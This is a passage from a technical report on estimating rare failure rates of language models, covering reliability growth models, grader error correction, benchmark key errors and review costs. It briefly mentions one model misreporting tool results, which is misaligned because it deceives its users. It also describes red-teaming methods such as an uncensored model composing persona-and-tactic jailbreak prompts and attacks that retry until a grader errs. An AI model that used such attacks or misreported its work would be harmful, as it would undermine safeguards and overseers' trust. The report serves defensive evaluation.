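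The databases don't count incidents in a consistent unit, either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor starts from clusters of news articles about the same event, and that both the monitor and the AI Incident Database sometimes combine related events. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is one entry for events that Anthropic counts as three incidents or six runs.

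Such collections are still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children. Harm appeared more often alongside misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment than alongside defects in the model. In one case, students used an image tool to make fake nude pictures of classmates, who had never used it. A test of how often a chatbot gives bad answers to children would not have measured that risk. But the paper reports counts, and news coverage may favour some kinds of harm over others, so the proportions don't show how likely each kind is.

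Changes in reporting can also create a false trend. If the true number of incidents stays the same but the share that journalists report rises from 10% to 20%, the database count doubles. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate the total number of incidents, including those missing from both. With 200 incidents on one list, 100 on the other and 50 on both, the estimated total is 200 × 100/50, or 400. This requires the lists to be independent. Databases compiled from the same newspapers overlap too much, so the estimate would probably be too low.

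The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities. This should improve incident counts, at least for regulators, but they will still need exposure figures to calculate a rate.

### Data that would connect the two rates

To connect red-team results with incidents, a developer would have to publish:

- the number of conversations and agent tasks in each period, separated by product, tools and active safeguards
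- the estimated share that are attacks, how many attempts each attacker makes, and how many attacks the detection system misses
- the red team's goals, its attempts per goal and the judge's error rates for each model
- successful attacks and accidental failures in real use, under the same definitions the red team used
- the harms that followed, including those that users and outsiders reported, and how thoroughly the developer looked for others.

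The developer could then forecast the number of successful attacks before a release and compare the forecast with an audit afterwards. In the example, two conversations per million contain a successful attack, so a random sample would need about 50 million conversations to find 100 of them. A filter would greatly reduce the number of conversations to review. Suppose it flags 100,000 of the billion conversations, including 9,000 of the 10,000 attacks. A random sample of 6,000 flagged conversations would contain about 540 attacks and 108 successes, enough to estimate the success rate among flagged attacks to within about 10%.

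The developer also has to sample the conversations that the filter didn't flag, because the attacks it misses may be the ones most likely to succeed. If the developer samples three million of these and finds no successful attack, the unflagged conversations in the billion could still include up to 1,000 successes, at 95% confidence. With about 1,800 successes among the flagged conversations, the total could be from roughly 1,800 to 2,800.

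## Whether finding and fixing failures raises reliability enough

Developers usually fix the failures that testing finds, then test again and fix whatever turns up next. A *reliability growth model* predicts the future failure rate from the times of the failures found and fixed so far. If its forecasts were trustworthy, a developer could count the testing done before the last fix as evidence of reliability, instead of starting again with a new run without failures.

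### Three formulas

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest models in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with N faults, that every fault causes failures at the same constant rate φ, and that programmers remove each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure. After i fixes, the failure rate is

φ(N − i)

so every fix lowers it by the same amount.

Goel and Okumoto's model treats N as an expected number instead of a fixed one. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, gives the expected number of failures by time t as

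μ(t) = N(1 − e^(−φt))

and the failure rate at that time as

λ(t) = Nφe^(−φt)

Suppose a program is expected to have 100 faults, each of which causes failures at a rate of 0.01 per hour and is fixed the first time it does. At first the program fails about once an hour. After 500 hours, the expected number of faults left is 100 × e^(−5), or about 0.67, and failures occur about every 150 hours. These figures are averages over many such programs. About half of the programs would have no faults left, and a program with one left would fail about every 100 hours.

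Musa and Okumoto assumed instead that each fix lowers the failure rate by a constant proportion, so early fixes help more than late ones. They also set no limit on the total number of failures. If λ₀ is the initial failure rate and θ is the proportional reduction per failure, their formulas are

μ(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1)

λ(t) = λ₀ / (λ₀θt + 1)

The choice of formula matters enormously. With an initial rate of one failure an hour and θ at 0.0135, the Musa-Okumoto model stays within two failures of the Goel-Okumoto example for the first 100 hours, when each predicts about 63 failures. No real test could tell them apart by then. At 500 hours, however, the Musa-Okumoto model predicts a failure every 8 hours instead of every 150. To reach aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, the Goel-Okumoto program needs about 2,100 hours of testing and the Musa-Okumoto program needs 74 billion.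 (Butler and Finelli rejected growth models for such targets because finding enough of the faults would itself take too long.)

Engineers also have to estimate N and φ from the failures they have seen. According to Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, the estimate of N is sometimes infinite and sometimes almost equal to the number of faults already found, which makes the program look nearly perfect.

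### Large and small faults

Real faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Edward Adams published the best-known evidence in 1984, from customers' reports of design errors in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. Littlewood reproduces his estimates for nine products. These are the figures for one of them, with the share of failures calculated from the other two columns:

| Average time for one such fault to cause a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
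|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Fixing every fault in the top row, a third of the total, would prevent less than 1% of failures, while fixing the 1.9% of faults in the bottom two rows would prevent about two-thirds. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, concludes from Adams's work that statistical testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures, but he treats a third of the faults as if they caused a third of the failures.

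Fixing a very rare fault can make the program worse. If the fix has more than about one chance in 3,000 of introducing a fault like those in the bottom row, on average it adds more failures than it prevents.

The faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so reliability improves quickly during testing and then more slowly. Littlewood reports data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

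### The worst-case bound

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a way to limit the failure rate without knowing how large the faults are. A fault that causes failures at rate λ survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is

λe^(−λt)

A frequent fault contributes little because testing has probably removed it, and a rare fault contributes little because it seldom causes a failure. The contribution is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e × t). With N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

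N / (e × t)

For 100 faults and 500 hours, the bound is 0.074 failures per hour, or one every 14 hours. That is eleven times the rate in the Goel-Okumoto example.

The next table applies the bound to 100 faults of the sizes Adams found. It also shows the result for 100 equally frequent faults with the same total failure rate at the start.

| Months of use, with perfect fixes | Faults left, Adams's sizes | Failures per month, Adams's sizes | Failures per month, equal faults | Worst-case bound |
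|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.087 | 0.087 | None |
| 500 | 89 | 0.013 | 0.056 | 0.074 |
| 5,000 | 62 | 0.0034 | 0.0011 | 0.0074 |
| 50,000 | 17 | 0.00036 | About 10^-20 | 0.00074 |

The equal-fault model is too pessimistic at 500 months and far too optimistic at 50,000. The bound holds throughout and is never more than six times too high.

Bishop and Bloomfield checked the bound against records of real software. In an experiment on three versions of a program with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound required. The worst exception came from a faulty fix. The telephone switches they studied sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, but did worse after installation at new sites. These checks were fairly generous because Bishop and Bloomfield based N on the faults eventually found, whereas a developer making a forecast has to estimate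 N beforehand. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming more about how fault sizes vary.

For more than eight faults, the bound is weaker than 3/t, the zero-failure bound from a clean run of the same length. Its advantage is that t includes all testing from the start, while a clean run has to begin after the last fix. The first bound limits the expected failure rate and has no confidence level, so the two bounds do not mean quite the same thing.

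### Counting failures seen once

The Good-Turing estimate avoids the need for N. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If n random trials produce n₁ kinds of failure that occur exactly once, the chance that the next trial produces a kind nobody has seen is about

n₁ / n

Let q be the probability that a trial produces a particular kind of failure. The probability that this kind occurs exactly once in n trials is nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives q(1 − q)^(n−1), which is the probability that this kind is absent from the first n − 1 trials and appears in the next. Summing this over all kinds gives the estimate.

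Suppose 100,000 randomly chosen conversations contain 40 failures of 12 kinds, and five of those kinds occur once. Unseen kinds then account for about five failures in 100,000 conversations. If the developer fixes all 12 known kinds perfectly and changes nothing else, the failure rate falls from 40 in 100,000 to about five in 100,000, an eightfold improvement. To reach one in a million, the developer would have to find kinds of failure that the sample did not contain.

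Because only five kinds of failure occurred exactly once, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. It also depends on how the developer groups failures. If every different wording counts as a separate kind, all 40 failures are unique, and the estimate implies that fixing them one by one would achieve almost nothing. That may be right if each fix covers only one wording.

### What changes with a language model

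Growth models rely on a fix removing one fault and leaving the rest of the program unchanged, but retraining a language model can change its behaviour anywhere. GPT-5.4, for example, gave less help with violent wrongdoing than GPT-5.2 but misreported tool results more often. Those models differed in more than their safety fixes, but any update can improve one behaviour and worsen another. Littlewood notes that growth models mostly assume perfect fixes or average out the occasional bad one. They therefore can't be used to tell whether the latest fix was bad.

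A fix may also cover too little. Because rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, as it did for Phi-4, training a model to refuse one version does not guarantee that it refuses the others. Bishop and Bloomfield considered a similar problem in conventional software, where engineers may need to see several failures before they can identify the fault. If each fault causes d failures before someone removes it, the bound becomes

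N × d / (e × t)

If each of 100 flaws has 50 wordings that must be fixed separately, the bound after 500 hours is 3.7 failures per hour. That is too loose to be useful, because the program in the Goel-Okumoto example failed only once an hour before any testing.

Measuring the time t is also a problem. Musa argued in 1975 that growth models should measure how long the program has run, because calendar time is a poor measure of how heavily people use it. Lyu reports substantial evidence that this improved predictions. An hour of red-teaming has no fixed equivalent in ordinary use, since one expert may spend it thinking about three prompts while an automated search sends 100,000. A curve fitted to red-team hours could at best predict what the same red team will find next.

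Even that prediction fails if the team changes its method, as a good team does when a developer blocks the old one. Bishop and Bloomfield describe programs that people use in several ways. When use moves to a part of the program that nobody has exercised, that part has had no effective testing time, and the failure rate jumps. They expect the jumps to average out over a long time if the same kinds of use keep returning. But attackers have no reason to return to methods that no longer work. For attacks, a record of the effort needed for the first success on each new version is more useful than a curve that combines all versions.

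There may also be no useful limit on the number of ways a language model can fail. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that if a program had infinitely many faults, each infinitely small, fixing them would never improve it. A language model can still improve, because one round of training can remove many related failures at once. But nobody knows how to estimate N for a language model, whereas engineers can at least estimate it for a new conventional program by comparing it with others of similar size.

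These problems are smaller for fixes outside the model. A separate program that limits medicine doses, for example, works for every wording and leaves the model's other answers unchanged. Growth models suit that part of the system about as well as they suit other software.

### Whether vulnerabilities run out

Security researchers have asked a similar question about conventional software, where attackers also keep searching after each fix. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for years. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), however, Ozment and Schechter studied the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years and found strong evidence that reports of vulnerabilities in its original code were becoming rarer. The decline was slow, and half of those vulnerabilities lasted at least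 2.6 years.

OpenBSD's developers take unusual care over security, so other software may improve more slowly. Much of OpenBSD's original code also stayed the same throughout the study, so the fixes accumulated. An AI developer who replaces a model every few months gives attackers a largely new target each time, although the developer can keep the old attacks as training data and tests.

### Repeated rounds on language models

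Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *ARES*. They worked with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and a reward model, which scores answers during training. Another model, with its refusals removed, wrote attack prompts by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a forensics expert asks how to fake a video for a courtroom demonstration. Combinations that worked became more likely to appear in later prompts.

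The search produced 4,000 samples and had a discovery rate of 63.5%. Liang and colleagues then retrained the reward model on its mistakes and used it to retrain the language model. When they repeated the search on the repaired system, the discovery rate was 4.3%, a fifteenfold reduction. (The search looked for mistakes by either model, so these rates may include cases in which only the reward model was wrong.)

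Repeating the same method shows that the repair worked on new prompts of the same general kind, not only on the old ones. It is weak evidence that the repair works against other methods. Liang and colleagues tested only single text messages built from their own list of components, and they did not design the repair for attacks that add strings of odd characters to a request.

Test prompts written by other people are a better check. The share of unsafe answers fell from 25% to 5% on one such set, HarmBench, and from 21% to 3% on another, StrongReject. These fivefold and sevenfold improvements are large, but smaller than the fifteenfold improvement. We would expect this difference if a repair works best against the method that found the failures, although the measures are not identical.

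The HarmBench results also show diminishing returns. Training on 2,000 samples from the search reduced unsafe answers from 25% to 9%, and training on twice as many reduced them only to 5%.

A single drop from 63.5% to 4.3% over two rounds doesn't show how much further rounds would help. Suppose a model's failure rate is one in 10,000 and the target is one in 30 million. If each further round also cut the rate about fifteenfold, three would be enough. But the same drop is consistent with a rate that eventually falls in inverse proportion to total testing, as in the Musa-Okumoto model. The developer would then need about 3,000 times as much testing as it had already done.

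Liang and colleagues expect progress to slow. They judged many of the remaining failures to be cases where people could disagree about whether an answer was harmful, and they warn that eliminating these usually makes a model refuse too much. One of their comparisons supports this. When they left out the training data meant to prevent needless refusals, unsafe answers on StrongReject fell from 3% to 1%, but refusals of harmless requests on another test rose from 10% to 19%. If needless refusals count as failures, the total may well have increased.

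Ge and colleagues ran more rounds in an earlier study, *MART* (2024), training an attacking model and a target model against each other so that the attacks changed as the target improved. After four rounds, the target's violation rate had fallen by up to 84.7%. If each round had removed the same proportion, that would be about 37% per round, a much smaller reduction than the single repair in *ARES* achieved. The models and measures differ too much to say how far the changing attacks explain the difference.

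A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the failures they report, could provide a longer series. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that pays for jailbreaks, buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough, and updates its models with the new examples every 24 hours. Such a programme would produce hundreds of rounds a year. But reports could fall because jailbreaks have become scarcer or because participants have lost interest, so the developer would also need to record how many people searched, for how long and for what reward.

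### Growth curves as a record of progress

Growth models are most useful for a narrow system with stable use and frequent failures, such as an airline's refund agent. The airline can review a random sample of requests every week, count the errors, and note which fixes it made. A curve fitted to those counts shows whether the agent is improving and how much the last month's fixes helped. If the last twenty fixes barely changed the error rate, the airline may do better to have employees check large refunds than to keep fixing rare mistakes.

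The curve can also support short forecasts. Littlewood reports that accurate predictions are often possible for conventional software with modest reliability targets, if the tests resemble real use. No model works everywhere, and nobody can choose the best one in advance, so engineers run several on the same series of failures and see which has predicted it well so far. Ullah, Morisio and Vetro’ compared eight models this way on fifty sets of failure data, measuring how well each fitted old failures and predicted new ones.

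No comparable collection seems to exist for language models. To build one, developers would record each round of testing and repair, including the number of trials, the kinds of failure found, the changes made and any failures that returned. They would also publish a forecast of the failure rate before each new round. If the forecasts include a median waiting time to the next failure, about half the actual waits should be longer. If 15 or more of 20 waits are shorter than forecast, the forecasts are probably too optimistic, because correct medians would produce that result only 2% of the time.

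Such forecasts are cheap to check for short answers. If a developer predicts that the next version will fail once in 20,000 answers, about 500,000 random trials would measure the actual rate to within roughly 20%. At the earlier assumed price of $0.004 per trial, the test would cost $2,000. The same number of trials would cost $2.75 million for two-hour agent tasks at $5.50 each.

The new trials should come from current traffic, because rerunning old prompts can only show that old failures are gone. Developers should also test each fix on rewordings of the original prompt that they kept out of the training data. For attacks, they could use two red teams that work separately and use different methods. They would fix only the failures that one team finds, then retest the attacks that the other team had used successfully on the old version. If those attacks now succeed less often, the repair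 also helps against failures found by a different method. The other team would then look for new attacks on the repaired version, since its old ones cannot reveal flaws that the repair introduced.

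## Whether graders can recognise failures this rare

Counting failures requires a grader that can tell them from good answers. When failures are rare, even a good grader can make far more mistakes than there are failures.

### The noise floor

A grader's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of good answers that it passes. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − Sp. With a true failure rate of p, the expected share of flagged answers follows the same formula as for the judges of red-team attacks:

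r = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and its grader catches every failure but wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. In 3 million answers, the grader flags about three failures and 3,000 good answers. A model that never failed would also get about 3,000 flags, and chance typically moves that count by about 55 either way, so nobody could tell the two models apart by counting flags. Even a tester who knew the false-alarm rate exactly would need about 100 billion answers to measure the failure rate to within 10%, a thousand times as many as with a perfect grader.

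Missed failures distort the measurement less than false alarms do. If the grader misses failures at random, n answers without a flag give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(Se × n), where Se is the share of failures the grader catches. This is twice the usual zero-failure bound of 3/n when the grader misses half of all failures. If the grader never recognises one kind of failure, a test with no flags gives no bound on the rate of that kind.

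When failures are common, a grader's missed failures and false alarms can partly cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommended titles that don't exist in a catalogue, the grader made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so the measured rate was off by a net 0.04. At a failure rate of one in a million, missed failures can lower the flag rate by at most one in a million, so they can't offset a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

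### Correcting for the grader's errors

Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 22% of answers, the corrected failure rate is (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language-model graders. The tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded.

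The correction becomes useless for rare failures because the false-alarm rate is itself an estimate. Suppose people check 10,000 good answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten. The false-alarm rate is then about 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. If the grader also flags 0.1% of the test answers, the corrected failure rate is zero, but the range around it runs from −0.08%, which is impossible, to 0.05%. The upper end is one failure in 2,000, which is 500 times a target of one in a million.

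Lee and colleagues also derive the variance of the corrected rate. They count correct answers, so for failures the roles of Se and Sp switch:

Var ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of test answers, and the calibration set contains m₀ good answers and m₁ failures. When p is tiny, the last term is close to zero, and in a large test the middle term dominates. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, m₀ has to be about a billion to bring the standard error down to one in a million. People who could grade that many answers wouldn't need the automatic grader, because grading 3 million would be enough to demonstrate the target directly.

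This problem affects published corrections even when the failure rates are much higher. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue were negative because the specificity estimate was based on three human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to identify which of 65,704 pairs from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the study sets any observed rate below 3.2% to zero. With only 94 pairs, the classifier's real false-alarm rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%.

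Confidence intervals have to include this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration count, so that a grader with no observed errors doesn't count as perfect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* instead recalculates the result 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of papers and new values of Se and Sp, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

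Another method, PPI++, starts from the failure rate that people found in the calibration set. It then adds the difference between the grader's flag rates in the test and in the calibration set, multiplied by a weight λ. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), this works better with weak graders than the Rogan-Gladen correction does. But if the calibration set contains no failures, the best weight is zero, and the tester has only the zero-failure bound from the human labels.

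Fiedler also warns against calibrating a grader on one model and reusing the result for another. He summarises a grader by J = Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, the same grader had a J of 0.09 for answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. A comparison that used one calibration for both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. A developer who replaces a model therefore has to recalibrate the grader.

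### Language-model graders against experts

Recent comparisons of graders with experts show false-alarm rates far above one in 1,000. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 answers that a language model had graded. The grader had missed 26 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper reports these as rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, but those are shares of all 270 answers. Based on the paper's other figures, the grader missed about 13% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

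In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded answers to legal questions. It caught about 97% of the wrong answers but also marked 15% of the correct ones as wrong, often because they were true but not specific enough.

These answers were harder to grade than most real traffic. A grader with a 13% false-alarm rate on answers to dangerous requests may have a far lower rate on answers about recipes and spreadsheets, so a tester should measure specificity on the same mix of inputs as the test. Repeated attempts also give a grader more chances to raise a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified samples and found that attacks that retry until the grader reports success disproportionately exploit its false alarms.

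Graders have particular trouble with difficult answers. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) gave five models 4,181 competition mathematics problems and graded the answers with two language models. The choice of grader changed which model came first, and on the hardest problems it changed one model's score by 12 percentage points. Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Fourteen of these disagreements came from errors in the benchmark. In the rest, the older grader, Omni-Judge, was wrong 96.4% of the time, mainly because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equivalent. The mathematicians did not examine cases where the graders agreed, so they would have missed any mistakes that both graders made.

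### Errors in the answer key

A grader that compares answers with a key also inherits the key's errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples of fifteen popular benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one leading model got wrong. In a sample of 300 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, they removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. Faulty questions or answer keys had caused more than half of the models' apparent errors in 8 of the 14 benchmarks for which they could compare errors before and after cleaning.

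Models made real mistakes on the 274 GSM8K problems that remained after the cleaning. OpenAI's o1 made two, and most other models made more. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly, got a whole number of buses and then rounded up to the next number anyway. It did this about 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. Developers who had blamed bad labels for the last few per cent of errors would have missed this pattern.

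Two audits in 2026 found more serious flaws in harder benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was not in the problem description, and others checked for features that the description did not include.

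That makes about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. The share among the other 362 is unknown, and 59.4% would be a poor estimate because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept a wrong fix, since models would have appeared to solve those problems.

The FrontierMath audit covered the whole benchmark, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with definite answers. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that the June update, which followed human review, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

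### Mistakes and disagreements

Some of these labels are plainly wrong. One arithmetic problem in Vendrow and colleagues' sample starts with "You had 14 bags" and asks how many bags you have, but the answer key gives 2. Anyone who checks can see the error, so more checking leaves fewer such labels.

More checking won't settle cases on which competent people disagree. The two safety experts who labelled the 270 answers had a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was 0.88 for the legal answers, where the raters had an official answer and the relevant documents. Clearer rules can therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not to one case in a million. Lee and colleagues assume that a protocol agreed in advance resolves such disagreement.

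If one answer in 10,000 is debatable, graders could report a failure rate anywhere from zero to 100 in a million without making a mistake. A developer with a target of one in a million should write the grading rule before the test, count clear failures and debatable answers separately, and specify which of them the target covers.

The three definitions of failure in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* show how much the rule matters. The study's grader treats a response to a harmful request as a failure unless it explicitly refuses, even if the response is safe or academic. People could reasonably disagree with that rule, and it has a large effect on the comparison between Gemma and GPT-OSS:

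| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful answers and missing refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful answers, missing refusals and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma ranks below GPT-OSS under all three definitions, but the size of its disadvantage varies more than fourfold.

A language model labelled all 72,620 outputs in the study, and people reviewed 100 of them by hand. Even if all 100 labels were right, the zero-failure bound on the grader's error rate would be 3%, more than twice GPT-OSS's rate of harmful answers.

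### The cost of two-stage review

The most effective remedy for false alarms is to have a person check every flagged answer. The tester then doesn't need to know the automatic grader's false-alarm rate, which only determines how many answers people have to read. For a target of one failure in a million answers, the test needs 3 million answers, which cost $12,000 to generate and grade automatically at the earlier prices. Each human check costs $1.

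| False-alarm rate of the automatic grader | Answers for people to check | Cost of checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 300,000 | $300,000 | $312,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 30,000 | $30,000 | $42,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | $300 | $12,300 |

Having people grade all 3 million answers would cost about $3 million. Two-hour agent tasks and their automatic grading cost $16.5 million, and checking 3,000 flags at $20 each adds only $60,000.

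The table assumes that neither stage misses a failure. If the automatic grader catches 87% of failures and the reviewers recognise 95% of those, the combined sensitivity is 83%. The test then needs about 3.6 million answers and costs about $18,000, assuming one false alarm in 1,000.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the 3,000 flags, 30 good answers count as failures and a model that meets the target fails the test. The developer can send every confirmed case to three more experts, which adds about $5,000 at an assumed $50 per opinion. But a program and a reviewer have already misjudged the good answers among these cases, so the experts may well make the same mistake.

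Reviewers should also not see the automatic verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the paper acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it. In a two-stage review, reviewers see only flagged answers, so hiding the verdict only works if the developer mixes in some unflagged ones.

### Finding the failures that the grader missed

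People can look for missed failures by auditing a random sample of unflagged answers. Auditing 10,000 of them costs $10,000 and, if no failures are found, shows only that fewer than three in 10,000 are failures, a limit 300 times the target. Showing that fewer than one in a million are failures would cost $3 million, as much as grading everything by hand. Random audits can therefore detect a grader that misses many failures, but they can't affordably confirm that it misses almost none.

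Testing with planted failures takes less work. If someone inserts 59 known failures among the answers and the two stages catch all of them, the stages' combined sensitivity is at least 95%, at 95% confidence. As with the flaws planted for a red team, this test covers only the kinds of failure that someone has already thought of.

Adding a second automatic grader can reduce either missed failures or false alarms, depending on how the two graders' flags are combined. Suppose each grader catches 90% of failures, has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, and makes its mistakes independently of the other. If a flag from either grader sends an answer to a person, the pair catches 99% of failures, but false alarms roughly double. If both must flag an answer, the false-alarm rate drops to one in a million, but the pair catches only 81% of failures. The first rule suits two-stage review, because an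 extra flag adds only a little work for the reviewer, while a failure that isn't flagged never reaches them.

Graders can share blind spots, and so can human panels. Three experts independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but at least 16% of them were still flawed.

Mechanical checks avoid judgment almost entirely. Kim and colleagues could compute the right answer to every arithmetic question, so they could distinguish one model's failure rate of 0.025% from another's of 0.061%. A noisy answer key would have hidden the difference. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, ask AI systems to settle 68 open mathematical problems in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Lean will almost never accept an invalid proof, but a person still has to ensure that the formal statement matches the original problem. The hidden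 tests in SWE-bench Verified are also mechanical, but they rejected correct fixes because people had written the wrong requirements into them. Beyond simple limits on doses, nobody has a mechanical check for dangerous medical advice.

### The lowest rate that practice supports

Published tests support upper bounds of about five failures in a million for tasks that can be checked mechanically, as in the arithmetic tests by Kim and colleagues.

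The lowest published flag rates for open-ended answers are around one in 100,000, from OpenAI's replayed conversations. False alarms are included in that rate, so they must be at least as rare. The true failure rate can't exceed the expected flag rate divided by the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of failures it catches. If the grader catches at least half of all failures, one flag in 100,000 answers means at most about two failures in 100,000. The sensitivity is uncertain, though, because comparisons with experts mostly use a few hundred answers to difficult requests, not rare failures in ordinary conversations.

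Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million for short answers is affordable if the automatic grader has reasonably high specificity. Developers would have to publish the human verdict on every flagged answer, the share of planted failures that each stage caught, and how many answers the experts still disagreed on. Outside experts should write the planted failures and base them on incidents from real use, including some that the developer's own grader missed.
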